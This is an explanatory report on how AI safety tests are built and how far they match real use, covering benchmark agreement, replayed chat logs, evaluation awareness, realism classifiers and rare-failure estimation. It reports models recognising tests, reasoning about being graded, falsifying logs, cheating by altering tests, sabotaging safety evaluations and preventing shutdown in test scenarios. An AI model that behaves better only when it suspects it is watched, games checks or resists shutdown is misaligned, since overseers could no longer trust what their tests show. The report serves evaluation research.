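Many other safety tests disagree on how models rank, which is evidence against a single general safety trait determining the rankings. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compares 12 models on four benchmarks and reports a Kendall's W of 0.10, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were among the safest models on a benchmark of harmful requests to agents, but attacks on another benchmark succeeded against them every time.

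Tests of chat models also suggest that there are several underlying traits. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), which analyses 134 models on eight benchmarks, a single factor explained 47% of the variation and three explained 77%. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) found that rankings on safety benchmarks didn't correlate consistently, even on those meant to measure the same concept. It notes that such a concept may have several dimensions, so low correlations don't necessarily mean the benchmarks are badly made.

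These results are evidence against a single trait that governs every kind of safety. They don't rule out a weaker tendency that a narrow benchmark could miss but that shows up when a test averages over many behaviours, as Petri and the WildChat score do.

Eleven models is also a small sample. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), two agent benchmarks seemed to rank seven models in roughly opposite orders, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was 0.02 with 18 models. A correlation of 0.973 is much less likely to be due to chance, but it could still change with models that are closer in age or quality.

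### An OpenAI grader and ChatGPT logs

The judge might favour OpenAI's models, as Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge. Anthropic saw signs of this in its first Petri study, where GPT-5 rated three OpenAI models as less misaligned than other judges did. Sheahan and Carroll repeated their grading with o3 and got almost the same order for the 15 models, with a correlation of 0.971 and 5 of 105 pairs reversed. But o3 is an OpenAI model too, so it could share the bias. The close match with a competitor's chart is better evidence that any favouritism had little effect on the ranking of those 11 models. Grading the same replies with Claude or Gemini would be a more direct check.

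In longer WildChat conversations, a new model has to continue from replies that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear whether this makes WildChat better at predicting the behaviour of OpenAI's models than that of other companies' models. The Petri comparison can't resolve this, because it is between two tests and includes no real failure rates from other companies.

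### What an outside evaluator can use

For ordinary chat with an OpenAI model, an outside evaluator can use WildChat to estimate roughly how common a failure is and to look for new failures. A published estimate should include a range of about a factor of ten in each direction. Even that range may be too narrow, because Sheahan and Carroll ran the models with the safety systems OpenAI uses in production, while an outsider working through the API may not have ChatGPT's instructions, tools or safeguards.

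Some improvements are possible without private data. Sheahan and Carroll used a plain random sample, so their results don't show whether giving more weight to topics that are more common in ChatGPT would reduce the errors. Researchers could take rough weights from OpenAI's published usage figures, then use the failure rates in the paper to check whether the weighting reduces the errors for GPT-5.4.

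The measured errors apply only to ChatGPT. An evaluator who replays WildChat through another company's model can report how often the model fails on those conversations, but has no measurement of how far that rate might be from the rate among the company's users. Williams and colleagues encourage other AI companies to measure this difference by comparing public logs with their own traffic.

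## Whether a model can tell a test from real use

Many written tests look like tests, and replaying real conversations avoids this problem. A prompt is realistic if it could pass for something a user sent, whereas a test set is representative if it contains each kind of request in the same proportion as real traffic.

A test set can be realistic without being representative, or representative without being realistic. The pharmacy tester's 1,000 copied messages about prescription status are realistic, but they represent only one kind of request. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts are also real but unrepresentative. A tester could instead count each kind of request in the pharmacy's log and write 1,000 prompts in exactly those proportions, all in the style of "Test case 212: a customer enquires whether a prescription is ready." That set would represent the mix of requests but would be unrealistic,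 because customers don't write that way.

Realism matters because a model that recognises a test may behave differently on it. Let $f_D(c)$ be the model's failure rate on real requests in cell $c$, and $f_T(c)$ its failure rate on test prompts in the same cell. The gap between the deployment rate and the rate measured in the test is

$$F_P-F_Q=\sum_c\big[P(c)-Q(c)\big]f_D(c)+\sum_c Q(c)\big[f_D(c)-f_T(c)\big].$$

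Matching the proportions removes the first sum but not the second. Suppose an assistant gives bad advice in 5% of real conversations but only 1% of those it identifies as tests, and it recognises 99% of test prompts. A test set with exactly the right proportions would then give a failure rate of 1.04% instead of 5%. Importance weights can't fix this because they correct only the proportions.

### The classifier test

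One way to check whether two samples come from the same distribution is to try to tell them apart. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe how to do this with a classifier. Applied to transcripts (full records of conversations, including any tool calls), the steps are:

1. Take equal numbers of test and real transcripts, label each with its source and shuffle them.
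2. Set some aside and train a classifier on the rest to predict the source.
3. Measure the classifier's accuracy on the transcripts set aside.
4. Compare that accuracy with 50%, which is what guessing would achieve.

If the sources are identical, the accuracy on $n$ transcripts varies around 50% with a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt n)$. For 200 transcripts this is 3.5 percentage points, so an accuracy above about 56% would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

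Researchers who study language models often prompt a model to pick out the test instead of training a classifier. A trained classifier can learn any regular difference between tests and real use, including ones a model would never detect while working on a task. A prompted model relies on what it has already learned about tests, so its answer is probably closer to what the tested model would detect.

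An accuracy clearly above chance is good evidence that the sources differ. A near-chance result shows only that this classifier didn't find a difference in this sample. A difference might still show up with a larger sample or a better classifier. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula, a classifier with a true accuracy of 55% would pass the 5% significance threshold only 41% of the time with 200 transcripts, but 94% of the time with 1,000. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) describes these tests as unsuitable for small data sets, because the examples used for training can't also be used to measure accuracy.

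Even a large sample and a good classifier can miss a rare giveaway. If 2% of test transcripts clearly reveal that they are tests and the rest are indistinguishable from real use, the best possible accuracy is 51%. But those 2% could be the transcripts in which the model has a chance to do serious harm. An accuracy far below 50% is also a sign that the transcripts differ, since a judge that consistently mistakes real transcripts for tests must be detecting some difference between them.

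### What GPT-5.2 recognised

Williams and colleagues compared real, simulated and traditional test conversations, all with replies by GPT-5.2. They used three measures, which capture different things:

- **Detection when asked:** a separate call to GPT-5.2 reads the whole transcript and classifies it as real use or an evaluation.
- **Stated awareness:** a monitor checks whether the model's own reasoning mentions, without prompting, that it is in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as intended).
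- **Reasoning about oversight:** a monitor checks whether the model reasons about how someone might grade or watch it. OpenAI (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, calls this "metagaming". It includes obeying an instruction because a monitor might notice a violation, even if the model has no view on whether it is being tested.

Fortune (2025) quotes Claude Sonnet 4.5 telling a tester, "I think you're testing me". Statements like this appeared in about 13% of the transcripts from one automated assessment.

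The results for GPT-5.2 were:

| Conversations | Detected when asked | Stated awareness | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
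| OpenAI-Proof QA (private questions) | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |
| MonorepoBench (private coding tasks) | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |

Scheming tests check whether a model will deceive or sabotage. The last four rows are capability tests, so the researchers didn't expect models to say they were in an alignment evaluation there.

This detector would be about 97% accurate on an equal mix of real and traditional test transcripts, but only 49.9% accurate, close to chance, on an equal mix of real and simulated ones. Each sample contains over 200,000 conversations, so small samples don't explain the near-chance accuracy. The gap between 5.38% and 5.12% is about four standard errors, which suggests a real but tiny difference.

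However, the detector's task was to tell evaluations from real use. A classifier trained to tell simulated replies from real ones might well do better than chance. The error in forecasting calculator hacking showed that the simulated environment differed from the real one.

The 26.80% rate for scheming tests comes mostly from one of the 15 data sets, in which the model can sabotage a safety evaluation. That data set supplied about 6,000 of the 10,000 samples and had a rate of 43.68%. Across the other 14, the rate was about 1.8%, which is still roughly 100 times the rate in real use.

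### Detecting a test and behaving differently

The detector's reasoning suggested that it relied largely on obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called `solution.py`. Most of the real conversations it wrongly labelled as evaluations seemed to involve users testing the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. The detector was therefore partly picking out exam-like requests, which real users also make.

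A test's format can be recognisable without changing the model's behaviour. The detector identified nearly every AIME transcript, but GPT-5.2 rarely reasoned about oversight while solving the problems. A monitor rated how much such reasoning affected the model's decisions from 0 to 100, and the average was 0.25 for AIME and 72.7 for the reward-hacking tests. The second figure is worrying, but it comes from one model's interpretation of another's reasoning rather than from an experiment.

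Format can also distort measurements of a model's internal state. To detect evaluation awareness, researchers sometimes train a "probe", a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) concludes from tests on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that probes can respond to benchmark formatting instead of the context in which the model is used. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that a paired design separating format from context still finds a signal of context, so format may not be the whole explanation.

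Researchers can check whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour by keeping the task the same and varying only how test-like it sounds, as *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) recommends. Results so far conflict, so testers can't assume that models always behave better when they recognise a test. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) that suppressing awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour and adding awareness reduced it. Tests would then understate harmful behaviour in real use. But *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* found that rewriting prompts to seem less like tests led to more refusals and less deception, with a 29% drop in deception for Claude Opus 4.1.

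A fall in stated awareness is also ambiguous. In a test where o3 could falsify a log, OpenAI found reasoning about oversight in 54.9% of samples late in one stage of training and 2.7% after release. Misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight. OpenAI is still trying to tell which.

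### Simulating tools for agents

Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat. A coding agent can make hundreds of tool calls, and a new model may run commands that the old one didn't run, so the log won't have their results. Letting an unreleased model run them on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues instead had GPT-5.4 simulate the tools' responses. They used about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees worked with the coding agent Codex. A separately prompted GPT-5.4 served as the discriminator. It was given the start of a session and two continuations, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one.

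With a basic simulator, the discriminator took the simulated version for real 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator also had:

- the original session, so that a repeated command could get the same result, including failures such as a lost connection
- the code as it stood at the time, in an isolated environment where the simulator could run commands
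- a searchable database of tool calls and responses from other sessions
- read-only access to network services

The additions that the researchers tested separately each seemed to help, and the benefits seemed to add up.

The discriminator had picked out the real version 88% of the time against the basic simulator, so the near-chance result isn't explained by a weak discriminator alone. But the researchers spent eight rounds improving the simulator's prompt against the discriminator's, while strengthening the discriminator too, so a new discriminator might detect something that this one missed. The sessions also came only from work for which OpenAI had a complete copy of the code.

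Comparing a model's behaviour in tests and in real use is a more direct check. When GPT-5.4 continued its own past sessions with simulated tools, it showed misaligned behaviour at rates similar to those in the real sessions.

### Making invented scenarios more realistic

Some situations are too rare or dangerous to find in a log, so testers have to invent them. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of cues that can make a model suspect it is being tested. Environment cues, such as a fake-looking tool result, are mistakes that a tester can fix. Task cues come from the situation itself, such as a request to help change the values of the model's own replacement, so removing them may defeat the purpose of the test.

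Anthropic tried to reduce environment cues in Petri 2.0, the January 2026 version of its auditing tool. A "realism classifier" checks each of the auditor model's messages before it reaches the tested model and returns implausible ones for rewriting. Researchers also rewrote the scenarios by hand, for example by adding specific names and places.

| Change | Median fall in evaluation awareness, Claude models |
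|---|---|
| Rewritten scenarios | 21.7% |
| Realism classifier | 37.2% |
| Both | 47.3% |

These are relative falls, so about half of the awareness remained. Anthropic had been working to reduce stated awareness and had no firm evidence of the effect on awareness that models don't mention. For most models, rates of misaligned behaviour stayed broadly similar. Several models took fewer unrequested actions, probably because the rewritten scenarios made the opportunities easier to miss. Making a test more realistic can therefore also change its difficulty. Anthropic also lists realism among the main changes in Petri 3.0.

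Souly and colleagues, at the UK government's AI Security Institute, rebuilt Petri's environment to imitate the coding tool Claude Code. They paired simulated transcripts of ordinary coding tasks with real sessions from their staff and asked models which of each pair was the test. Most models did worse than chance, and the best, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, was 62% accurate. But every model could still recognize as tests the scenarios that offered an opportunity to sabotage safety research, and the high stakes often came up in the models' reasoning.

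Task cues don't necessarily invalidate a result. Souly and colleagues point out that a model given the same tasks in deployment should be just as suspicious there. But models probably aren't doing many of these high-stakes tasks yet, so there is little real use to compare with.

Their study also shows why the measures of awareness should be reported separately. With reasoning turned on, the Opus 4.5 preview mentioned possible testing in 17.1% of cases, compared with 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5, but the preview was slightly better at identifying tests when asked.

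Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave Petri's auditor real system prompts (a product's standing instructions), tool definitions and codebases. They measured the "realism win rate", the share of comparisons in which a judge mistakes the test transcript for the real one. In debugging scenarios where the model could cheat by altering a test, the rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. Sonnet 4.5 didn't cheat significantly more or less, but the tests were still easy enough to recognise that this is weak evidence of how it would behave in a fully convincing test.

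The same resources barely helped in a scenario where the model could prevent its own shutdown, and the win rate stayed near zero. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and adding the resources as well brought it to 19.3%. The judge also rated real WildChat conversations about harmful requests as less realistic than ordinary ones. A harmful test prompt may therefore seem less realistic than everyday traffic even if a user wrote it. The fairest comparison is with real harmful requests, but Kissane and colleagues had only 10 such conversations in a comparison set of 30.

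The realism win rate also depends on the order in which the judge sees the transcripts. In tests from March and April 2026, Menon found that test transcripts won more often when shown second, by 30 to 43 percentage points with Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and 7 to 9 with Opus 4.5. Alternating the order doesn't fully solve this, since a judge that always chose the second transcript would produce a win rate of exactly 50%.

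Menon also had the judges score each transcript on its own. The highest-scoring test transcript scored no higher than the lowest-scoring real one, which implies a win rate of zero, while Sonnet 4.5's direct comparisons gave 28% to 45%. The experiment used only ten test transcripts and ten real ones, but this gap is a good reason to report both kinds of score. Scores for single transcripts can also depend on how the question is worded, so *EvalDetectBench* (2026) averages the answers to several questions from a pool of 20. Three of the 20 don't mention evaluation and instead ask about signs such as whether the conversation seems spontaneous.

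## Rare failures and the limits of sampling

A test set can match real traffic in mix and style and still miss a serious failure because it is rare. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous reply in one conversation out of every 10 million. A tester who replays a million random conversations has a 90% chance of finding none. But if the product handles 100 million conversations a day, it will give about ten dangerous replies every day.

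### What zero failures can show

If a model fails on a share $p$ of inputs, the chance that one random test passes is $1-p$. The chance that $n$ independent tests all pass is therefore

$$(1-p)^n\approx e^{-np}.$$

To get an upper bound from a clean result, find the failure rate at which a test of this size would come out clean only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

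The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For the 520 prompts in AdvBench, it gives the earlier 0.57% bound, so the model could still fail about once in every 174 replies.

A model with a true failure rate above 0.57% would fail at least once in more than 95% of such tests. This is not the same as a 95% chance that the true rate is below 0.57%, because that chance also depends on what the tester knew beforehand.

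By the same rule, a tester needs about 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-10-million failure at least once. Estimating the failure's rate to within roughly 10% takes about 100 failures, which means collecting about a billion conversations.

### When a clean result is informative

Kaur uses this arithmetic to calculate how large a test must be before a clean result is meaningful evidence of safety. The paper is a single-author preprint. Kaur describes the mathematics as elementary, traces the underlying bound to 1983, and assumes failure rates instead of measuring them. The paper's useful contribution is a set of sample sizes that a developer can look up before running a test.

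| What the test should achieve | Failure rate of 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model that fails this often has less than a 5% chance of passing | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| A clean result halves the odds that the model is unsafe | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| A clean result cuts those odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| A clean result cuts those odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

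Seven of the eight public test sets that Kaur examined have at least 299 prompts, enough to reliably detect failures that occur once in 100 prompts. The largest has only 2,100, too few to do the same for failures that occur once in 1,000.

The last three rows compare an "unsafe" model with an "acceptable" one that fails half as often. Telling them apart is harder because the acceptable model can fail the test too. With 299 prompts, a model that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing, but one that fails 0.5% of the time has only a 22% chance. A clean result therefore cuts the odds that the model is unsafe about 4.5-fold. For a catastrophic failure, half of an unacceptable rate may also be unacceptable, so the first row is probably more relevant.

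If nobody can afford to run more than 100,000 prompts, a test that finds no failures can't halve the odds that a system has a failure rarer than about one in 72,000 prompts. Kaur concludes that, in that case, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

The paper also finds that, with 520 prompts and an unsafe rate of 1%, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single observed failure. However, a model with a 1% failure rate should fail about five times in 520 prompts, and the acceptable model between two and three times. A single failure is therefore also evidence for the acceptable model, as Kaur acknowledges, which makes the finding a weaker defence of clean results than it may seem. A clean result outweighs a failure that is evidence for the unsafe model only when the unsafe rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

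### Similar prompts and independent trials

All of these figures assume independent trials, which prompts written from one template are not. To get the effective sample size that Kaur uses for such prompts, a tester divides their number by

$$1+(m-1)\rho,$$

where $m$ is the average number of prompts per template and $\rho$ is the correlation between results from the same template. If the 520 prompts came from 52 templates with a correlation of 0.1, they would count as about 274 independent prompts, and the rule of three would give a bound of 1.1% instead of 0.57%. Kaur treats this as an approximation and prefers a beta-binomial model, which lets each template have its own failure rate. With the same numbers, it gives a bound of about 0.8%.

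Test messages are even less independent when a person attacks the model interactively. An expert who sends 100 messages, choosing each one based on the last reply, has run only one trial. That trial can still provide strong evidence. In a hypothetical example from the paper, an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. The same reduction would take about 4,400 fixed prompts at a failure rate of one in 1,000. But the developer can learn the 90% figure only by trying the campaign on a model already known to be unsafe, and Kaur finds that almost no laboratory reports doing this.

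The assumption could also fail if a model recognises tests. If the model behaves well whenever it detects signs of a test, 520 clean replies may all have that same cause.

### Different ways for a failure to be rare

A failure rate of one in 10 million can arise in more than one way. One user in 10 million might send a message that always makes the model fail, or the model might fail once in every 10 million replies to ordinary questions. In this report's notation, the first case has a tiny $P(x)$ and a large $f(x)$, while the second has a common input and a tiny $f(x)$.

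A tester looking for rare inputs needs many different prompts, and one reply to each may be enough. Common prompts are enough for finding rare outputs, but the tester has to draw many replies to each. Drawing more replies to the same prompts doesn't show how the model handles prompts that aren't in the test set.

A failure can also depend on an input that no current product accepts yet, so no random sample of past traffic, however large, will contain it.

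### Sampling where failures are likely

For rare inputs and rare outputs, testers can oversample the cases most likely to fail, then correct for the oversampling with the importance weights described earlier for reweighting test results.

In the pharmacy example, suppose one message in 10,000 gives a child's weight in pounds, and the assistant recommends an overdose in reply to 1% of those messages. The overall rate of overdose recommendations is then one in a million. A random sample of 10,000 messages would contain about one such message and almost certainly no overdose recommendation.

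The tester instead uses 5,000 messages with weights in pounds and 5,000 other messages. About 50 of the replies recommend an overdose. Messages with pounds make up 0.01% of traffic but 50% of the test, so each of these failures gets a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5, or 0.0002. The estimated rate is

$$\frac{50\times0.0002}{10{,}000}=0.000001,$$

which is the correct one in a million. Random sampling would have needed about 50 million messages to find as many failures.

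The method works well here because the tester correctly guessed where the failures were. Suppose the assistant also gives dangerous advice on one in 100,000 of the other messages, for a reason nobody has thought of. The true rate is now 11 in a million, but there is a 95% chance that the 5,000 other messages in the test include no such failure and the estimate stays near one in a million. In the remaining 5% of tests, a single failure with a weight of about 2 raises the estimate to around 200 in a million. The estimate is correct on average, but any single test will probably give a figure that is far too low.

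### Searching for rare inputs

Wu and Hilton tried this approach in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), using very small language models with one, two or four layers. They defined eight artificial kinds of input, such as strings of random English words, for which they could calculate the probability of every possible string. They counted a "failure" when the model chose one particular token as its next word. To find the true rates, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs of each kind, then selected tokens that the model chose between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. The rarest of these tokens occurred only about four times in the sample.

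Each estimation method could then use only 65,536 runs of the model. Two of the methods searched for inputs that produced the target token and weighted the results. They guided the search with gradients, which show how changing each input token would affect the output. One method adjusted every position in the input separately. The other changed one token at a time in a random walk, so it could find tokens that worked only in combination. The random walk did better on the larger models, probably because their outputs depend more on such combinations.

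A third method, which used no search, recorded the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs, split each record into two uncorrelated parts, and paired every first part with every second part. This turns $n$ records into $n^2$ artificial ones, enough to estimate rates far below one in $n$. The search methods were more accurate, but both approaches beat random sampling.

The approaches make different assumptions about unobserved cases. Weighted search assumes that the search can reach the inputs that produce the target. If it finds none, the estimate is zero, which often happens with the rarest targets, according to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026). Pairing the activations assumes that the two parts are independent, a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. The same paper finds that violating this assumption mainly leads to overestimates.

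Wu and Hilton illustrate the weakness of search with a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a fixed-length code that looks random. Finding an input that produces a given hash is practically impossible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating hashes as random. A model with a secret trigger phrase could be similarly hard to search. This is why the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* looks for ways to estimate the probability of rare failures without finding the inputs that cause them.

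These experiments differ greatly from testing a deployed chatbot. The weights require the probability that a user will send a particular message, which nobody can calculate. Wu and Hilton suggest using another model to generate the inputs, since its probabilities are known, but the result would then describe that model's imitation of users. They also rescaled each method's estimates before scoring them, using the true rates of other tokens, which a tester with a real product wouldn't have.

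### Extrapolating from the worst prompts in a small sample

Jones and colleagues use the worst prompts in a small test to estimate how likely the worst prompt in a large deployment is to produce a failure. Prompts that never produce a failure in testing still differ in their probability of producing one, called the elicitation probability. If the highest elicitation probabilities rise steadily as the sample grows, a tester can extend the trend to the size of the deployment.

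One method for forecasting rare failures converts each elicitation probability $p$ into a score, $-\log(-\log p)$, and plots the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare each is. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, predicts a straight line under fairly general conditions.

Suppose the elicitation probability is $10^{-8}$ for the worst prompt in 100 and $10^{-4}$ for the worst in 1,000. The exponent has halved from −8 to −4, and the straight line means that it will keep halving with each tenfold increase in prompts. The forecast is therefore $10^{-2}$ for the worst prompt in 10,000 and $10^{-1}$ for the worst in 100,000. That last prompt would fail a tenth of the time, even though no prompt in the 1,000-prompt test had more than a one-in-10,000 chance of failing.

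A small change in the starting points changes the forecast a lot. If the worst prompt in 1,000 had a probability of $10^{-5}$, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be about 1%, nine times lower.

To test the method on misuse, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 requests and checked them on 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the worst request was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests.

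The average error was much larger, at 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50). If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of 3,000 or more on average. Most of these probabilities were tiny because the researchers measured the chance that the model would produce one exact sentence. In a smaller experiment, they drew real replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a key term. The average error there was only a factor of 1.5, and three times out of four the forecasts were right about when the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

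The method assumes the unseen prompts continue the trend of the seen ones. In the pharmacy example, a test of 1,000 random messages has a 90% chance of containing no weights in pounds. The ten highest scores would then come from other faults, and the line through them could not be used to predict the overdoses.

The method also assumes that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution. This was true in the experiments because one model wrote both sets from the same instructions. Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when the kind of prompt changes, and they warn that attackers may adapt to the model. Their largest "deployment" was also at most 1,000 times the size of the test, while going from 1,000 prompts to a billion is a millionfold extrapolation.

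### Rare replies to the same prompt

Most safety tests draw one reply to each prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) drew 10,000 replies to each of 313 plainly harmful requests, without any jailbreak. The table compares these replies with the single reply the model gives when it always chooses the most likely next token.

| Model | Requests with a harmful reply, one reply each | Requests with at least one in 10,000 replies |
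|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of these apparent failures may be grading mistakes. A grader that wrongly flagged one safe reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply for 63% of requests, even if every reply were safe. The actual grader flagged far fewer requests for Olmo, so its error rate on Olmo's replies must be lower than one in 10,000. But when failures are this rare, even an excellent grader's mistakes can account for many of the apparent cases.

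Drawing 10,000 replies per prompt takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues sample from an unsafe version of the model, which produces harmful replies much more often. They make this version by activation steering. They compute the average difference between the model's internal activations on safe and unsafe examples, then add this difference to the activations while the model generates a reply. They weight each reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. These weights are easier to get than weights for user messages, since a model computes a probability for everything it generates.

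The estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary replies but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For instance, 500 samples were enough to estimate a failure rate of around one in 10,000. In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri also use a less safe version of a model, and report needing 30 times fewer samples to estimate rare harmful behaviour in Qwen 3 4B.

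The comparison covers only requests for which ordinary sampling found at least one harmful reply, so the paper's estimates for the rarest failures are untested. For one request, about belittling someone because of their gender, the estimated chance of a harmful reply is five in a trillion, and checking that would take hundreds of billions of ordinary replies.

The main assumption is that the unsafe version fails in the same ways as the original. Angell and colleagues mix in some of the original model's probabilities, which guarantees that every reply the original could write remains possible, though some may still be unlikely. If steering makes a model comply with harmful requests, but the original's real fault is to include an error in helpful answers, the samples may never include that fault.

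The wording of a request also greatly affects the failure rate. The researchers had Grok-3 rephrase 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to attack the model. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated failure rate was about one in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rephrasing. A failure that is rare for one wording can therefore be common for a slightly different one, and a tester who resamples only the first wording will miss it.

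Angell and colleagues also used 30% of these rephrasings to predict the worst failure rate among the other 70%, with good results. But the split was random, so nearly every request had rephrasings in both groups. The test shows that the method can predict the effect of new wordings of familiar requests, which is easier than predicting the effect of new requests. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can use it only on open models.

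### Choosing which conversations to grade

A company with a large log may already have recorded rare failures but be unable to grade every conversation to find them. OpenAI describes LASER ("Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively") as combining logistic classifiers with reasoning models to identify high-value data for evaluation. A logistic classifier is a simple model that turns a list of numbers, here presumably an embedding, into a probability.

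The name suggests a loop in which a reasoning model grades some conversations, the classifier learns which others look similar to the failures, and the reasoning model grades those next. If one in 10,000 conversations is a failure and the classifier can find a group where one in 100 is, each hour of grading finds 100 times as many failures as it would with random sampling.

A loop of this kind assumes that undiscovered failures resemble the known ones in the embedding. It could collect hundreds of examples of one fault and never find another elsewhere in the embedding. The failure rate among the selected conversations would also greatly overestimate the rate for all traffic, unless the company recorded each conversation's chance of selection and weighted the results to correct for it. Grading some conversations chosen at random would help with both problems.

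### Inputs that nobody can send yet

Suppose the pharmacy will let customers upload photos of their prescriptions starting next month. A tester can take 500 photos now and measure how often the assistant misreads them. Converting that error rate into a deployment rate requires knowing how many customers will send photos, how blurred the photos will be and how crumpled the prescriptions will be, so there is no $P(x)$ to use in the weights until the feature exists.

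The Good–Turing estimate can't fill this gap either, because it assumes that future messages come from the same distribution as past ones, and a new feature changes the distribution.

Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, argues that some failures inevitably appear only when a model is exposed to the full range of real use. Her approach uses reasoning models to look for signs of problems in users' responses. This can catch problems that no tester imagined, but only after they have reached someone, and only if the user reacts. A parent who receives the wrong dose for a child may not notice the error and may reply with thanks, which gives the reasoning model no sign of a problem.

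A small trial with real customers at least produces real photos. If 3,000 customers each upload one and the assistant misreads none, the rule of three puts the failure rate for customers like these below 0.1%. Jones and colleagues point out that beta tests don't account for changes over time, and the people who try a new feature first may well photograph their prescriptions more carefully than later users.

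## Realistic coverage against worst-case coverage

A trial with real customers shows how an assistant handles the photos people usually send. A tester looking for a dangerous misreading would do better to photograph a crumpled prescription in the dark. Most developers can't do as much of both kinds of testing as they would like, so they have to decide which matters more.

### The case for realistic coverage

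The argument for taking test prompts from traffic has three premises:

1. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much harm to expect.
2. Expected harm depends on how often each failure will happen.
3. Prompts that testers select for difficulty give the wrong frequencies.

One objection to realistic testing is that some decisions don't depend on expected harm. A company might refuse to release a model that gives anyone a workable recipe for a nerve agent, however few people ask for one. Defenders of realistic testing can reply that language models give almost any text some tiny probability, so requiring zero risk would rule out every model, and the company must still choose a rate it will tolerate. But that rate may be far too low to check with a sample of traffic.

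Expected harm also depends on how severe a failure is, not only on how often it happens. If estimates of the damage from one bad reply differ by a factor of 1,000, measuring its frequency to within 10% does little to improve the estimate of expected harm. This objection is weaker for everyday failures, such as wrong advice about a tax form, because people can roughly agree on how bad those are.

Importance weights can sometimes correct the frequencies in a set of selected prompts, but only if the tester knows how the selection changed them. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) makes the same point about ordinary software. Unless testers sample inputs according to expected use, the chance that a test hits a fault "bears no necessary relation" to the chance of failure in use. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts have this problem because OpenAI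 picked conversations that had gone badly, and nobody knows how much more common that made failures.

### The case for worst-case coverage

The opposing argument also has three premises:

1. Some harms are too severe to average with ordinary mistakes.
2. Attackers search for a model's weak points and adapt when a defence blocks them.
3. Past traffic doesn't contain future attacks.

In principle, an average can include severe harms if each failure is given a severity score, but it is hard to collect enough data to estimate that average. Suppose 1% of messages produce an ordinary mistake, and one in 10 million produces a disaster a million times as bad. The disasters then account for 91% of the expected harm, but a random sample of 100,000 messages has a 99% chance of containing none.

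Most attackers may not be inventive, which would weaken the premise about them. In the fake-news study described earlier, most experienced participants imitated existing jailbreaks, so an ingenious attack from a research team may never be used against the product. But only one person has to find an attack and post it for others to copy. There is little evidence on how quickly attackers adapt. Piet and colleagues' detector missed more jailbreaks as it aged, but weekly retraining largely kept up with the changes. Old logs therefore lose some value, though not necessarily quickly.

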